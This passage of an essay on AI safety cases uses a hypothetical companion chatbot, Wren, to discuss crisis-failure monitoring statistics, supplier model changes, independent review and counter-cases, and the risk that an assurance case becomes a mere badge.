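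The company also needs a trigger for a rising failure rate. Suppose clinicians read the conversations of 300 randomly chosen users in crisis each week. Over four weeks they would cover 1,200 people, and at the threshold of 1 in 1,000 they would expect to find 1.2 failures. They investigate every failure, but reopen the whole case if they find four or more in four weeks. The chance of that is:

| True failure rate | Expected failures in four weeks | Chance that the case reopens |
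|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.2 | 3% |
| 2 in 1,000 | 2.4 | 22% |
| 5 in 1,000 | 6 | 85% |

The trigger would probably catch a fivefold rise within a month but would usually miss a doubling. A lower trigger would catch more rises but also cause more false alarms.

This review covers only the crises that the detector finds. If the detector misses 300 people a week among two million others, they make up about 1 in 6,700. Clinicians who read the conversations of 1,000 randomly chosen users would probably not find any of them. The company therefore needs reports from outside, as drug regulators do. Users, relatives, doctors and crisis lines should have an easy way to report harm, preferably to a body that the company doesn't control. *Technological folie à deux* recommends that clinicians routinely ask patients how they use chatbots, which would help them recognise cases worth reporting. Even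 a few good reports could rebut a claim.

Software can handle some of the updating. In *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, Zhao proposes machine-readable safety claims, each tied to a particular version of a model and to the test results behind it. When developers change the model, the system recalculates the claims and blocks the release if any of them breaks a rule. Wren's makers could use this to stop an engineer from releasing a new version without rerunning the crisis tests, though the software could not determine whether those tests resembled real crises.

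Changes at the supplier are harder to manage. Lee and colleagues point out that the owner of a model may alter it without telling the companies that build on it. Makers of railway and car components commonly supply a safety document stating the conditions for using a part and how it can fail. Barrett and Bloomfield's group found that developers of the most capable AI models do not give their customers an equivalent. Without one, Wren's makers have to find the model's weaknesses themselves and start again after each change.

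### What exists and what is missing

A competent company could do about half of this work now. The costs below are rough estimates for Wren, except those reported in the sources.

| Component | What exists | What somebody has to invent | Cost or requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded claim | Models from other industries | Nothing | A few days, and a willingness to print the exclusions |
| Baseline | Randomised waiting lists | A comparison that lasts for years | About 12,600 volunteers for three months; lost subscriptions |
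| Hazard log | Several techniques and lists of known failures | A way to tell how complete the log is | Two independent teams for some weeks, including users and relatives |
| Threshold | Methods for consulting people | An accepted limit for psychological or relational harm | A paid panel, and eventually a regulator |
| Argument | Notations and templates | Tested links from chatbot behaviour to lost relationships | Months of specialist work, then years of research |
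| Evidence | Simulated crises, replayed conversations, short trials | Simulated users that reliably predict harm; measures of long-term dependence | Clinicians, consent to use private conversations, and studies of a year or more |
| Defeaters | Registers and hostile review | A sound way to turn doubts into a level of confidence | Outside reviewers with access to the evidence |
| Monitoring | Random checks and version records | A shared reporting scheme, and safety documents from model suppliers | About 75 hours of clinicians' time a week, at 15 minutes for each of 300 users |

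A company with two million users can afford two full-time clinicians, but one with 20,000 may not be able to afford the whole programme. More than 170 clinicians helped OpenAI improve ChatGPT's replies, and they reviewed over 1,800 of them. Small companies would need to share tests and reviewers, or the method would favour the largest firms.

Companies with few users would also need a long time to study crises. If 0.15% of users are in crisis each week, a product with 20,000 users would have 30 cases a week, and observing 3,000 would take nearly two years. Companies could pool their evidence, but only if their products behaved similarly.

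Lee and colleagues describe a possible review process in which a developer would build the case with one set of tools and a government body or accredited reviewer would check it with another. A registry would store the verified versions and share them with oversight bodies. If the public could read the registry too, anyone could see whether Wren's makers had quietly dropped a harm from their claim after a bad result.

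The reviewers should include people whose task is to prove the company wrong. Barrett and Fox's group recommend outsiders, because developers have blind spots about their own systems. Bloomfield and Rushby go further and suggest a "counter-case", a full argument for the opposite conclusion. A counter-case about Wren might start from the claim that Wren profits from loneliness and include all the evidence for it. The board might find the counter-case almost as convincing as the company's own case, which it might not have learned from a list of separate doubts.

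### Would the case become a licence to do harm?

Critics could object that all this work would produce only a badge. Wren's makers would put "independently assured" on their website, worried relatives would relax, and the company's lawyers would cite the document in court. The Nimrod aircraft also had a safety case, and the people who wrote it began by assuming that the aircraft was safe.

AI has made the objection stronger. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues argue that a good safety case used to be evidence that its writers understood the system. Pressure to release products quickly has weakened that connection, and so have AI tools that write coherent documents for people who may not understand them. A language model could now draft Wren's hazard log, argument and answers to 40 defeaters in a few hours, and a tired reviewer might find nothing obviously wrong.

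They propose that the person who decides on release should also write a short argument that they understand enough to decide, including a list of what they don't understand. An assessor would then test whether the decision-maker can explain the case, reason from it, predict the effects of a change, challenge it and revise it. For example, Wren's chief executive might have to work out, without help, what happens to the crisis claim if simulated users are too polite. The group has designed such tests but not yet tried them on decision-makers, so nobody knows whether they would identify someone who only appears to understand the case.

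The objection applies differently to Wren's two main branches. In the crisis branch, the board would be permitting harm, up to 39 critical failures in three months by its own figures. Anyone who accepts a risk above zero does the same, and without a case the company could release Wren anyway and never calculate the number. In the dependence branch, a badge would be false, because the company has no evidence about long use and users would read "assured" as covering the harm they were most likely to worry about.

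The company should therefore publish a statement rather than a badge. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend that evaluators summarise a case for the people who will rely on it, explaining why and under what conditions they should trust the system. Wren's summary would fit on one page, with an expiry date at the top. The three failures a week and the unanswered question about relationships would appear in the same type size as the claim.

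This kind of honesty creates a legal risk for the company. If a user dies after a failed conversation, the family's lawyer could quote the company's own estimate that such failures would happen. A cautious company lawyer would advise leaving the number out, and the company would then describe the remaining risk only as "low" in its next safety case. Companies will have good reason to write vague safety cases unless the law punishes a missing estimate more heavily than a frank one.

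Review also does not fully answer the objection if the company chooses and pays the reviewers, because it can replace those who reject its case. Somebody outside the company needs the power to reject the case, demand changes and withdraw approval when a trigger condition is met. Where nobody has that power, the company can still use the case to find problems and let critics check its reasoning, but it should not advertise the case as approval. Even an independent body could start approving cases without proper scrutiny, so it should publish its decisions. If it approved its first 50 companion chatbots without asking for any changes, the critics would probably be right.
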